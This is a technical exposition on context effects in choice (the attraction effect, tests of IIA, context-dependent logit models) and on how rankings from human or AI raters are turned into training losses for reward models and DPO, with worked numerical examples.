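The attraction effect appeared in dozens of later studies, nearly all of which described products by numbers. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) tested whether the effect still occurs when people can see or taste what they are choosing. In three experiments, some people saw a number and others saw a picture of the same attribute, either a wheel shaded to show the probability of winning a gamble or a photograph showing a television's image quality.

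| Choice | People | Attribute shown as | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | 507 | Number | 14% | 28% |
| | | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, smaller prizes | 791 | Number | 21% | 37% |
| | | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | 240 | Number | 33% | 57% |
| | | Photograph | 53% | 35% |

The decoy raised the target's share substantially whenever people saw numbers, but not when they saw pictures. Overall, Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of five comparisons that used only numbers and in two of five that added pictures or words to the numbers. They found none in the 27 studies where people could experience at least one attribute directly or learned about it without numbers. They also failed to reproduce five published effects with more realistic products. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness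 and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014), Yang and Lynn reported 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 product classes. Only 11 of them produced a reliable effect, significantly fewer than they expected from the statistical power of their studies.

The absence of an attraction effect doesn't show that IIA holds. Under IIA, a decoy should take share from the target and the competitor in proportion to their existing shares, so the target should lose a little. In the 19 comparisons that Frederick and colleagues ran with foods, films, hotel rooms and similar items, the target's loss averaged about 4.8 percentage points, weighted by sample size. IIA predicts a loss of about 3.4 points, and the difference is within sampling error.

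One of the 19 departs clearly from IIA. When people chose between two brands of bottled water, 70% picked the target. Adding a third brand, "Duck Fart Spring Water", reduced the target's share to 52%, though only 2% picked the new brand. Under IIA the target's share should have fallen only to about 69%. The competitor's share rose from 30% to 46%, which also violates regularity, but in the opposite direction to the attraction effect. Frederick and colleagues call this a repulsion effect and suspect it may be more common than attraction outside abstract experiments.

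Huber and colleagues replied in 2014 that a decoy has little influence on people who already clearly prefer the target or the competitor. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) quote this reply and see a limitation of the whole literature, which had studied only people who were close to indifferent. But clear prior preferences don't easily explain the table above. In all three experiments, the people who saw pictures were more evenly divided without the decoy than those who saw numbers, yet only the numbers produced an attraction effect. An even split could still hide strong preferences on both sides. *Preferential Attraction Effects with Visual Stimuli* (2023) notes that animals also show the effect and that it remains unclear why it arises only in particular domains.

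The attraction effect is therefore real but depends heavily on how people see the options. An analyst can't assume that an inferior item in a choice set will help the item it resembles, or that it will do no harm.

### Testing IIA in observed choices

Experimenters can add a decoy and compare two groups, but most choice data come from people whose options the analyst didn't control. Luce had already considered the simplest test, which compares the odds between two items in a pair with their odds in a set of three. He roughly estimated that it would take thousands of answers. For example, if the true odds are 1 in the pair and 1.2 in the set of three, and all three items are about equally popular, the analyst needs about 2,400 answers for each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

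Jerry Hausman and McFadden published a more general test in 1984. The analyst fits a multinomial logit model to everyone's choices, with utilities that depend on features such as fares and travel times. She then removes one option, say the red bus, discards everyone who chose it, and fits the model again to the remaining people and options. If IIA holds, the same formula describes how the remaining people choose among the remaining options, so both fits estimate the same coefficients and should differ only by chance.

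Suppose that each minute of travel lowers utility by 0.05 in the full data, with a standard error of 0.005, and by 0.08 in the reduced data, with a standard error of 0.010. The full data give the most precise estimate if the model is correct, in which case the variance of the difference between the two estimates is the difference between their variances:

0.010² − 0.005² = 0.000075.

The standard error is the square root, about 0.0087. The two estimates differ by 0.03, or 3.5 standard errors, so the analyst rejects IIA. If there are several coefficients, she combines the differences into one statistic and compares it with a chi-squared distribution.

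The test works only with such features. If everyone has the same options and the model has one strength per option and no other features, both fits reproduce the observed ratio of car drivers to blue-bus passengers, so they match whether or not IIA holds.

Even with suitable data, this test can give unreliable results. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) reviews other researchers' simulations of this test and several related ones. The tests often rejected IIA for data that came from a multinomial logit model, even in extremely large samples, and often failed to reject it for data that did not come from such a model.

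Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2016), in *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives*, also tested IIA statistically and studied a common remedy, the nested logit model. In the bus example, the commuter first chooses between driving and taking a bus, and then, if taking a bus, chooses a colour. IIA holds between the two buses but not between the car and a bus. The analyst has to know or discover which options belong together.

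Seshadri and Ugander asked how many answers any test of IIA would need, however cleverly a statistician designed it. Add up the sizes of all the choice sets in which IIA might fail, and call the total s. They proved that the number of answers must grow at least in proportion to √s if the test is to have a low error rate in the worst case. For d items and every possible set of two or more,

s = d × 2^(d−1) − d.

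√s is about 71 with 10 items, 3,200 with 20, and 4.7 million with 40. These are not sample sizes, because the bound also contains a constant, but they show how fast the requirement grows. It grows this fast because people could satisfy IIA in every set but one, and a fully general test has to be able to detect a violation in any set.

The lower bound is much smaller if the analyst cares only about certain sets. For all pairs of 40 items, for example, √s is about 39. A test may still need more answers than the lower bound.

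Most experiments that reject IIA involve three items and two choice sets. Seshadri and Ugander point out that these results are hard to extend to larger collections because the known effects often work in opposite directions. For example, adding an option similar to an existing one might draw people away from the existing one or toward it. An analyst who can't reject IIA in a large dataset may also have learned very little, since many violations would go undetected.

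### Strengths that depend on the choice set

One way to make testing manageable is to consider only some violations of IIA. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, use the fact that the utility of an item in any set can be written as the sum of the item's own utility, an effect from each other item in the set, an effect from each pair of other items, and so on. The multinomial logit model keeps only the item's own utility. Their context-dependent utility model also keeps the effect of each other item.

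Let c_ij be the effect of item j on the utility of item i. With the items' own utilities absorbed into these numbers, the model is

P(i | S) = exp(sum of c_ij over the other items j in S) / (sum of the same expression for every item in S).

It includes the multinomial logit model as the case where c_ij = −θ_j for every i. The utility of item i in S is then θ_i minus the sum of θ_j over all j in S, and that sum cancels from the fraction.

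The model can reproduce the bus example exactly. Suppose each bus lowers the other's utility by ln 2, about 0.69, and all other effects are zero. With all three options, the exponentiated utilities are 1 for the car and 1/2 for each bus, so the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. In any pair, the two exponentiated utilities are equal, so people split evenly. The model can also represent an attraction effect. If the target and competitor are equally popular and adding a decoy that nobody picks raises the target's utility by 0.5, the target's share rises from 50% to 62%.

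This flexibility requires more parameters. The rank-r version of the model reduces their number by giving each item two short lists of r numbers, one for how it responds to other items and one for how it affects them. It sets c_ij to the dot product of i's first list and j's second.

| Model | Free parameters for d items | For d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | d − 1 | 9 |
| Context-dependent, rank 2 | at most 2(2d − 2) | 36 |
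| Context-dependent, unrestricted | d(d − 1) − 1 | 89 |
| Separate probabilities for every set | (d − 2) × 2^(d−1) + 1 | 4,097 |

Seshadri and colleagues prove that an analyst can't recover the effects if all the choice sets have the same size. An analyst who has only people's favourites from sets of four can fit the model, but many different values of c_ij would fit equally well. Choice sets of two different sizes are enough if the data include choices from every set of each size, unless those sizes are two and d.

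To test IIA, the analyst fits both models and doubles the difference between their log-likelihoods. If IIA holds and there are enough data, this statistic has a chi-squared distribution with d(d − 2) degrees of freedom. In simulations with six items, the test wrongly rejected IIA slightly less than 5% of the time, as it should. A similar test against the model with separate probabilities for every set rejected IIA far too often.

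Seshadri and colleagues then applied the test to surveys of travel in the San Francisco Bay Area, which recorded 5,029 choices of how to commute and 3,157 of how to reach a shopping centre. The test rejected IIA with a p-value of 10⁻⁷. The context-dependent model also predicted held-out choices better than both the multinomial logit model and mixtures of such models, which allow for groups of people with different tastes.

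The travel data don't prove that adding an option changed anyone's preferences. Nobody assigned the options at random, and people who have a car available may differ in other ways from people who don't, so the odds between bus and bicycle could vary with the choice set simply because different people face different sets. In either case, the predictions of a model that fits one strength per item are wrong.

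### Context effects in rankings

Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (2023), in *Learning Rich Rankings*, a paper that first appeared in 2020, extend the context-dependent model to rankings in the same way that Plackett–Luce extends the multinomial logit model. If R_p is the set of items that remain when the rater fills position p, the probability of a ranking is

product over p of P(item in position p | R_p),

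where each factor comes from the context-dependent formula. As each item leaves the set, its effects on the others disappear. The number of parameters is the same as for single choices. A full ranking also supplies choices from sets of every size from d down to 2, which helps to identify the effects.

The next table compares how well the models fit held-out rankings. Each score is the average negative natural log of the probability the model gave to a ranking. Lower scores are better, and a reduction of 0.69 means the typical ranking became twice as probable.

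| Rankings | Plackett–Luce | Context-dependent, rank 1 | Context-dependent, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of sushi | 14.24 | 13.94 | 13.47 |
| Election, Dublin North | 8.36 | 8.18 | 7.59 |
| Election, Dublin West | 6.36 | 6.27 | 5.86 |
| Election, Meath | 8.46 | 8.23 | 7.56 |
| NASCAR race results | 113.0 | 112.1 | 102.6 |
| Search engine results | 12.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 |
| Collection of complete rankings | 5.52 | 5.53 | 5.54 |
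| Collection of incomplete rankings | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

For the sushi rankings, which Plackett–Luce already seemed to describe poorly, a model that treats all orders as equally likely would score 15.10. Plackett–Luce improves on this by 0.86 and the rank-8 model by 1.63, nearly twice as much. The collection of complete rankings shows no such improvement, and the race and search results provide little evidence about human preferences.

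In the elections, the two models predicted voters' first choices about equally well, and the gains came from predicting the next few places. The similar first-choice predictions are not evidence that first choices satisfy IIA, because all the voters in a constituency chose from the same candidates, and the multinomial logit model can match any set of shares when there is only one choice set. Violations can appear only from second place onwards, when the remaining candidates differ from voter to voter.

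Seshadri and colleagues suggest that many voters rank the candidates of one party and then stop. Such voters would make Plackett–Luce fail even if each had fixed preferences. Commuters who rank the red bus first would rank the blue bus second, just as the cat lovers always rank "feline" second. To fit such rankings, the context-dependent model has to predict that almost everybody prefers the blue bus to the car, though half the town would drive if those were the only options. So a model can fit rankings much better than Plackett–Luce and still mispredict what people choose from a smaller set.

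The richer model also needs more data. In simulations, the squared error of its unrestricted version was roughly proportional to d²/n, compared with d/n for Plackett–Luce. Seshadri and colleagues could prove only a much looser upper bound, proportional to d⁷/n, which they believe is too pessimistic.

Both context-dependent models use a table of effects between known items, so they can't make predictions about an item that isn't in the data. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) avoids this by estimating how the features of the options in a set change the importance of other features. *DeepHalo* (2026) instead uses a neural network with the same decomposition of utility and adds the joint effects of two or more other items, which can represent, for example, a decoy that helps its target only when a particular competitor is present.

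## How rankings by human raters are used to train reward models

Training a reward model on human rankings requires deciding how many responses each rater sees, what she reports about them, and which loss (a number that training minimizes) to use to convert her report into rewards. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes OpenAI's decisions for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, in enough detail to compare them with the theory of rank-breaking.

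### The InstructGPT procedure

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that checked, among other things, how well their rankings agreed with those of its researchers. For each prompt, such as a request to summarise a news article, a contractor saw between four and nine responses, most of them from a model that OpenAI had trained on human-written demonstrations. The contractor scored each response from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content. The contractor then ranked all the responses from best to worst, with ties allowed between those of similar quality, and the reward model's loss used only these rankings.

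A ranking of k responses gives k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The training set had 33,207 prompts, so the rankings gave roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, less any ties. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The rewards therefore reflect the preferences contractors expressed when told to put helpfulness first.

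For one ranking, the loss is

−2/(k(k − 1)) × sum over pairs of ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where the rater put response y_w above y_l, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the average negative log of the Bradley–Terry probabilities. If a rater orders four answers A, B, C, D and the model gives them strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the six probabilities lie between 4/7 and 4/5, and the loss is 0.40. A model that gave all four the same reward would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69.

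The rankings don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so after training OpenAI shifts every reward by the same amount so that the human-written demonstrations have an average reward of zero.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that they had to keep the pairs from one prompt together. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the training comparisons at the expense of accuracy on new ones. A response from a set of nine appears in eight pairs, so shuffling can produce eight separate updates from the same text. Repeated passes over the data also quickly led to overfitting.

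Ouyang and colleagues adopted a procedure in which the network scores each of the nine responses once, and the score differences for all 36 pairs contribute to the same update. This takes far less computation than scoring the responses again for every pair, and they report much better accuracy on held-out comparisons. Each batch contained 64 prompts and up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons. The pairs are still correlated, but they no longer cause repeated updates from the same response.

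### Thirty-six pairs from eight choices

A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, but the Plackett–Luce model treats it as only eight successive choices, since just one response is left for last place. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking can carry at most 18.5 bits of information, while 36 independent comparisons could carry 36 bits. If the responses are equally good, the ranking provides about as much information about their relative quality as 12 independent comparisons.

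InstructGPT's loss uses full breaking with equal weights, which means it splits each ranking into all of its pairs and weights them equally. Under Plackett–Luce, this is consistent for complete rankings, though somewhat less efficient than using the full likelihood. Responses sampled from one model for one prompt may well include near-duplicates. When these violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the extracted pairs still preserve the pairwise preference rates.

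The relative weights of rankings with different lengths are more questionable. If OpenAI divided by the number of pairs in each ranking separately, as the formula suggests, a ranking of four responses counted as much as a ranking of nine. When the responses are equally good, the most accurate weighting would give the longer ranking about three times as much total weight as the shorter one. Dividing this way doesn't bias the estimates under Plackett–Luce, but it wastes some of the information in long rankings.

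### What the theory guarantees for a neural network

Part of the consistency argument applies to any reward function. For each pair, the expected loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the true one. If raters follow Plackett–Luce with some true reward function, that function therefore minimises the expected loss over all pairs. A neural network that can represent this function minimises the loss by matching it, just as a table of strengths does.

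Training may not reach the target. Zhu and colleagues assume fixed features in their convergence results, and they note that these results don't apply directly to InstructGPT, which also adjusts the features during training. Adjusting the features makes the loss non-convex, so training can stop at a solution that is not the best one. Large-sample formulas for the variance also assume far more data than free parameters, but InstructGPT's reward model had six billion parameters and was trained on about 33,000 prompts.

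Khetan and Oh's error bound gives no guarantee here either. Raters compare responses only within a prompt, so the comparison graph is split into thousands of disconnected pieces and the α in the bound is zero. Prompts are connected only through the network's shared weights, which the bound doesn't cover.

Reward estimates that are accurate on average don't guarantee a good language model. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest estimated reward leads to an expected shortfall in reward of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the developer collects. If a response rarely appears in the data, its estimated reward may be far too high by chance. In the same example, a cautious policy that ranks responses by the low end of a confidence interval has a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

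InstructGPT's training includes a rough substitute for this caution. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from the version trained on demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues think their analysis justifies such penalties, because the penalties keep the model near responses that the data cover.

### What happens to ties

OpenAI encouraged raters to use ties but dropped tied pairs from training. Dropping them can turn a full ranking into the kind of partial ranking for which full breaking is inconsistent. For example, if a rater ties the two best of three responses, the remaining pairs are the same as if she had named only the worst.

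Dropping ties can also bias the reward model, depending on why raters declare them. Suppose A is three times as strong as B, and a rater declares a tie whenever her noisy utilities for them differ by less than 0.5. She prefers A about 65% of the time and B about 17%, and otherwise declares a tie. If the developer drops the ties, the odds of A against B become 3.8 instead of 3, so the reward model exaggerates the difference.

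In another model, published by Roger Davidson in 1970, the chance of a tie is proportional to the square root of the product of the two strengths. Dropping the ties then leaves the odds at exactly 3. If a developer instead counts each tie as half a win for both responses, the odds are 2.8 for the rater with the 0.5 threshold but 2.4 under Davidson's model with the same share of ties. The best way to handle ties therefore depends on how raters decide that two responses are tied.

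### Losses for whole rankings

A developer who doesn't want to split a ranking can use the Plackett–Luce loss, which is the negative log of the whole ranking's probability. If r_p is the reward of the response in position p, the loss is

−sum over p from 1 to k − 1 of ln [exp(r_p) / (exp(r_p) + … + exp(r_k))].

The difference from training on pairs appears in the first training step. Suppose the model starts by giving four responses equal rewards. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes each reward up or down, relative to its push on the top-ranked response's reward.

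| Position in the ranking | All pairs, equal weights | Plackett–Luce | Favourite only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Second | +0.33 | +0.56 | −0.33 |
| Third | −0.33 | −0.11 | −0.33 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | −1.44 | −0.33 |

When a ranking of four responses is split into equally weighted pairs, first place counts as much for a response as last place counts against it. Under Plackett–Luce, last place is stronger evidence than first, because the last response lost three successive choices, including one against a single rival. A rater who ranks from the bottom up would fit the opposite pattern, so this asymmetry is only as reliable as the model's assumption that raters choose from the top down.

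The same losses can train a language model without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call their method DPO. They start from the usual aim of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times a measure of how far the language model π has moved from a reference model π_ref. The best possible language model gives response y the probability

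π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible response, but Z(x) is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce probabilities. The developer can put the remaining term into either loss in place of the reward and train π directly. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt doesn't change the best language model, so it doesn't matter here that rankings can't determine these constants.

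Suppose β in the loss is 0.1, the default in their experiments. For the model to predict that 73% of raters prefer one response to another, the ratio of the two responses' probabilities must be about 22,000 times what it is under the reference model. Because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), two responses of 200 tokens each can reach this ratio with a change of only about 2.5% in each token's probability, up in one response and down in the other.

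Rafailov and colleagues derive the Plackett–Luce version but train on pairs. In one experiment, they generate four continuations for each of 25,000 film review openings, use a sentiment classifier to decide which are more positive, and extract all six pairs. Their dialogue experiment uses an Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses and a label for the one a person preferred.

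Other papers have adapted the method to longer lists. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) uses the full Plackett–Luce version, with automatically generated chains of video captions instead of human rankings. *STAIF* (2026), which trains models to follow complex instructions, ranks only the top response above the others and leaves the rest unordered, as in the last column of the table.

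*Mult-DPO* (2026) considers recommendations in which a user likes several items and rejects others, with no order within either group. Computing the Plackett–Luce likelihood then requires summing over the possible orders of the liked items, the same computational problem that led analysts to use rank-breaking.

DPO still assumes IIA, because the quantity that replaces the reward also depends on only the prompt and one response.

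### Rankings from volunteers and from AI models

OpenAssistant is a public dataset of conversations in which volunteers wrote most of the replies and ranked them. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 13,500 contributors and 161,443 messages in 35 languages. A volunteer sees two or more replies to the same message and orders them by preference. Volunteers can also rate messages on five-point scales for qualities such as creativity and politeness. A few volunteers did much of the work, so the rankings may not represent the whole group.

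For this dataset, several people rank each set of replies, and a variant of Tideman's method combines their rankings into one. In its standard form, this voting rule finds the majority preference for every pair, accepts those preferences from strongest to weakest, and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. A reply that beats every other by majority comes first, which the Borda count can't guarantee.

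Merging raters' rankings into one order removes information that a reward model could use. A 60:40 majority implies a utility difference of 0.41 and a 95:5 majority a difference of 2.94, but both may produce the same merged order. Breaking that order into pairs then gives one win for the majority's choice in either case. The reward model can learn that some differences are larger only by generalising from other prompts. With the individual rankings, a developer could estimate both differences directly.

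AI models can rank longer lists at little cost. GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each of about 183,000 prompts for the Nectar dataset, which researchers at Berkeley released in 2023. Full breaking would give 21 pairs per prompt, or about 3.8 million in total. The researchers instead trained their Starling reward model with the Plackett–Luce loss.

An AI rater may also use ties. *Are You Sure?* (2024) proposes ranking the same responses repeatedly to build better datasets. It has a prompt for the rater to assess each response briefly and then rank them all, using an equals sign for responses of equal quality. A developer who uses such rankings faces the same choice about ties as OpenAI did.

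### Pairs, graded pairs and longer lists

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues, treats pairs as the basic format and rankings as an extension. It also describes a format in which raters compare two responses and grade how strongly they prefer one. Meta used this format for Llama 2 in 2023, with four grades from "significantly better" to "negligibly better or unsure". NVIDIA's 2025 HelpSteer3-Preference dataset also contains graded human comparisons of two responses.

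Developers can use the grades in two ways. Meta subtracted a margin from the difference in rewards, which makes the loss

−ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − margin),

with a larger margin for a stronger preference. In terms of noisy utilities, σ(…) is now the probability that the preferred response wins by at least the margin. The other way is to replace the label "win" with a number between 0 and 1. If a developer codes "slightly better" as 0.75, the loss is smallest when the model predicts a 75% chance of preferring that response, which is a reward difference of 1.1. A label of 0.5 represents a tie. Either way, the developer has to choose the numbers, and different choices give different rewards.

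Companies' internal practices are harder to establish. Kilcher and colleagues noted in 2023 that human feedback data often remain proprietary, and public datasets may not resemble the data a company collects for its own models. The survey and these examples show that pairs are a common format, but they do not show what share of raters now compare pairs, rank longer lists or give scores.

Yu and colleagues say that rankings carry more information than pairwise comparisons but put a greater burden on raters. Ouyang and colleagues chose rankings because ranking produced comparisons faster. Both claims can be true, because a list takes longer to judge than a pair but yields more comparisons.

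If raters spend most of their time reading, rankings can save much of that time. A ranking of nine equally good responses is about as informative as 12 independent comparisons, for which raters would have to read 24 responses instead of nine. InstructGPT's raters also scored and labelled each response, so using a response in several comparisons saved that work too. The calculation assumes that a rater judges nine responses as carefully as two, and it leaves out the effort of keeping nine texts in mind.

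## Training experiments that vary the number of responses or the loss

When raters name only a favourite, near-duplicate responses can make a fitted model reverse the majority's preference. Xu and colleagues tested whether this error persists after training, first in a simulation and then with a real reward model. Later studies compare losses for ranked responses or try to correct for near-duplicates. All of these experiments used either simulated raters that follow a formula or AI models as judges, rather than human raters.

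### A simulation in which the majority loses

The simulation has ten possible messages of type 1 and 100 of type 2. Of the raters, 60% want any type-1 message and 40% want any type-2 message. An initial language model generates the messages in each choice set, and each message has an 80% chance of being type 1. Each rater picks a favourite at random from the messages she likes. Xu and colleagues then fit one reward to each type with the multinomial logit model and adjust the language model to raise its expected reward, with a penalty for moving away from the initial version.

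With choice sets of two and enough data, the trained model almost always generated type-1 messages, which the majority preferred. With larger sets, it almost always generated type-2 messages. DPO, which trains the language model without a separate reward model, gave the same results.

To see why, let p be the share of raters who prefer type 1 and ζ the share of type-1 messages that the initial model generates. Sets with only one type reveal nothing about which type is better. In the remaining sets of k messages, the average share of type-1 messages is

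F = (ζ − ζ^k) / (1 − ζ^k − (1 − ζ)^k).

If the two types had equal rewards, type 1 would win a share F of these mixed sets under the logit model, but it actually wins a share p. When p is below F, the model can fit the data only if type 2 has the higher reward. Xu and colleagues prove that, for k of three or more, the trained model's probability of generating type 1 then goes to zero as the data grow.

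The next table evaluates F for ζ = 0.8.

| Messages per set | Threshold F | Type with the higher reward when p = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | Type 1 |
| 3 | 0.60 | Neither |
| 4 | 0.66 | Type 2 |
| 5 | 0.70 | Type 2 |
| 9 | 0.77 | Type 2 |

A mixed pair always has one message of each type, so the threshold for pairs is one half regardless of the initial model. For three messages, the formula simplifies to (1 + ζ)/3, which here equals the majority's share. The theorem doesn't cover this boundary case, in which chance variation in the data determines which type gets the higher reward.

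A better initial model makes the failure more likely, because the choice sets then contain more messages that split the majority's votes. With four messages per set, a 60% majority prevails only if the initial model generates type 1 less than about 68% of the time.

The error in the rewards is modest. With four messages per set, the fitted strength of type 2 is about 1.35 times that of type 1, a reward difference of 0.30. The model then predicts that 57% of raters prefer type 2 in a pair, when 40% do. This error drives the share of type-1 messages from 80% to zero because the penalty stays fixed while the weight on the reward grows in proportion to n, the number of answers. If the penalty grew too, with a relative strength of 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments, the type-1 share would fall to 17%. With the same penalty and rewards learned from pairs, it would rise to over 99%.

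Some other training methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning is meant to produce a language model that reflects the range of people's preferences, so here it should generate type 1 60% of the time. It treats the logarithm of a message's probability as its reward. Since raters prefer type 1 by 3 to 2, each type-1 message ends up 1.5 times as probable as each type-2 message. But there are ten times as many type-2 messages, so the total probability of type 1 is only

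(10 × 1.5) / (10 × 1.5 + 100) = 13%.

Xu and colleagues prove that this share approaches zero as the number of type-2 messages grows. They prove the same for sequence likelihood calibration, which trains a language model to make the chosen response more probable than the rejected one by some margin. They expect both methods to favour long answers, since there are far more ways to phrase an idea in a thousand words than in ten. DPO avoids this problem because it measures each message's probability relative to the reference model's, which is also divided among the paraphrases.

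### One response against three

For the reward-model experiment, Xu and colleagues used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" They sampled answers from GPT-3.5, which tended to be brief, and from GPT-4, which tended to be more informative. GPT-4 also served as the rater. In 70% of cases they told it to choose as someone who wanted to learn more, and in the rest as someone who wanted a concise answer. It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether it saw two answers or four.

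One training set had 800 pairs, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. The other had 800 sets of four, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on each training set, using the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 as the base, and averaged the results over three runs. They tested every reward model on 1,000 new pairs.

The reward model trained on pairs agreed with the simulated rater on about 70% of test pairs. That is close to the best possible for a model that gives each answer one score regardless of which kind of rater is asking. The reward model trained on sets of four agreed less than half the time and tended to give GPT-3.5's answers the higher score.

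The logit formula predicts this reversal. GPT-3.5's answer wins 30% of the sets of four, while GPT-4's three answers share the other 70%, or 23.3% each. The fitted strength of a GPT-3.5 answer is therefore 0.30/0.233 = 9/7 of that of a GPT-4 answer, and the model predicts that 56% of raters prefer it in a pair. If IIA held, GPT-3.5's answer would have won far fewer sets of four:

0.3 / (0.3 + 3 × 0.7) = 12.5%.

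(Xu and colleagues give a similar illustration, in which a rater chooses the concise answer from a pair with probability 2/5. They say that under IIA two more informative answers would raise this to 2/3, but the formula lowers it to 2/11.)

The experiment changed both the number of answers and the balance between the two models. If each set of four had two answers from each model, each GPT-4 answer would win 35% of the time and each GPT-3.5 answer 15%, and the fitted ratio would be the correct 7 to 3. So the reversal comes from the imbalance. Using four answers is harmful when most of them are near-duplicates that appeal to the same raters, which is likely if one language model writes them all.

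Xu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that converting each judgment into several pairwise choices might be more robust. This conversion doesn't help when the judgment names only a winner. In 1,000 sets of four, GPT-3.5's answer would win 300 × 3 = 900 pairwise choices against GPT-4's answers and lose 700, so the odds would still be 9 to 7.

Conversion doesn't help in the simulation either. When type 1 wins a mixed set, it beats k(1 − F) type-2 messages on average, and when type 2 wins, it beats kF type-1 messages. Type 1 has more pairwise wins only if

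p(1 − F) > (1 − p)F,

which simplifies to p > F, the same condition as before.

Conversion works if raters rank all four answers, because full rankings preserve the 70% preference. If the order among GPT-4's answers is random, the Plackett–Luce loss also gets the direction of the preference right, but it predicts about 80% instead of 70%.

It is hard to say how often this happens to real reward models. Xu and colleagues report similar results with other prompts, but they simulated the raters by prompting GPT-4 with two opposed tastes, and their reward model was small. Developers who collect full rankings, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, avoid the problem caused by recording only the winner. The finding is more relevant to products that offer several suggestions and record which one somebody uses, such as the tools Xu and colleagues mention that propose replies to a customer-service agent.

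### Changing the loss but not the rankings

A comparison of a pairwise loss with a ranking loss is fair only if both use the same rankings. Otherwise the ranking loss may do better just because it had more data. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) includes one comparison that meets this condition and several that don't.

They generated five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts and ranked them with an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's eight-billion-parameter chat model, directly on different parts of these rankings. The next table gives the percentage of the trained models' answers that another AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred to reference answers. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are public collections of 805 and 500 prompts. The length-controlled figure adjusts for judges' tendency to favour long answers.

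| Information used | Loss | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First against last | Pairwise (DPO) | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 1.5 |
| Top two of five | Pairwise (DPO), all pairs | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 11.5 |
| Favourite of five | Multinomial logit | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 3.5 |
| Top two of five | Plackett–Luce | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 3.5 |
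| First against last | Mallows | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 1.5 |
| Top two of five | Mallows | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 | 3.5 |

The second and fourth rows use the same top-two rankings, and the Plackett–Luce loss does six to nine points better. On another test with prompts from the same source as the training data, it wins 64% of comparisons, compared with 52% for the other loss.

This gap is too large for the statistical theory to explain. Under the Plackett–Luce model, equally weighted pairs lose little information in sets this small, so the two losses should give similar results. The pairwise version also did worse than plain DPO, although a top-two ranking of five responses gives seven pairs instead of one.

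A more likely cause is how the pairs enter training. The all-pairs version took nearly eight times as long as plain DPO, about what one would expect if the program treated each of the seven pairs as a separate example. Doing that caused overfitting when OpenAI tried it for InstructGPT. Tang and Feng's comparison doesn't include a version that keeps each prompt's pairs in one update, so it may reflect the number of updates more than the loss.

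The table also gives little evidence that longer rankings help. Ranking the second-best response as well as the favourite barely changed the results for the multinomial logit and Plackett–Luce losses, and three of the four measures, including the further test, fell slightly. With the Mallows loss, AlpacaEval win rates were 51%, 53%, 53% and 51% when training used rankings of the top one, two, three and four of five responses. The standard error of about 1.7 points matches what sampling 805 questions would produce, so it probably omits variation between training runs, which would make these differences even less certain.

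The Mallows loss comes from a different model of choice, in which the items have a fixed order from best to worst. A rater picks an item with probability proportional to φ^s, where s is the number of better items in the set and φ is between 0 and 1. This model violates IIA. With φ = 1/2, the odds of picking the best item over the third-best are 2 to 1 when the set holds only those two, but 4 to 1 when it also includes the second-best.

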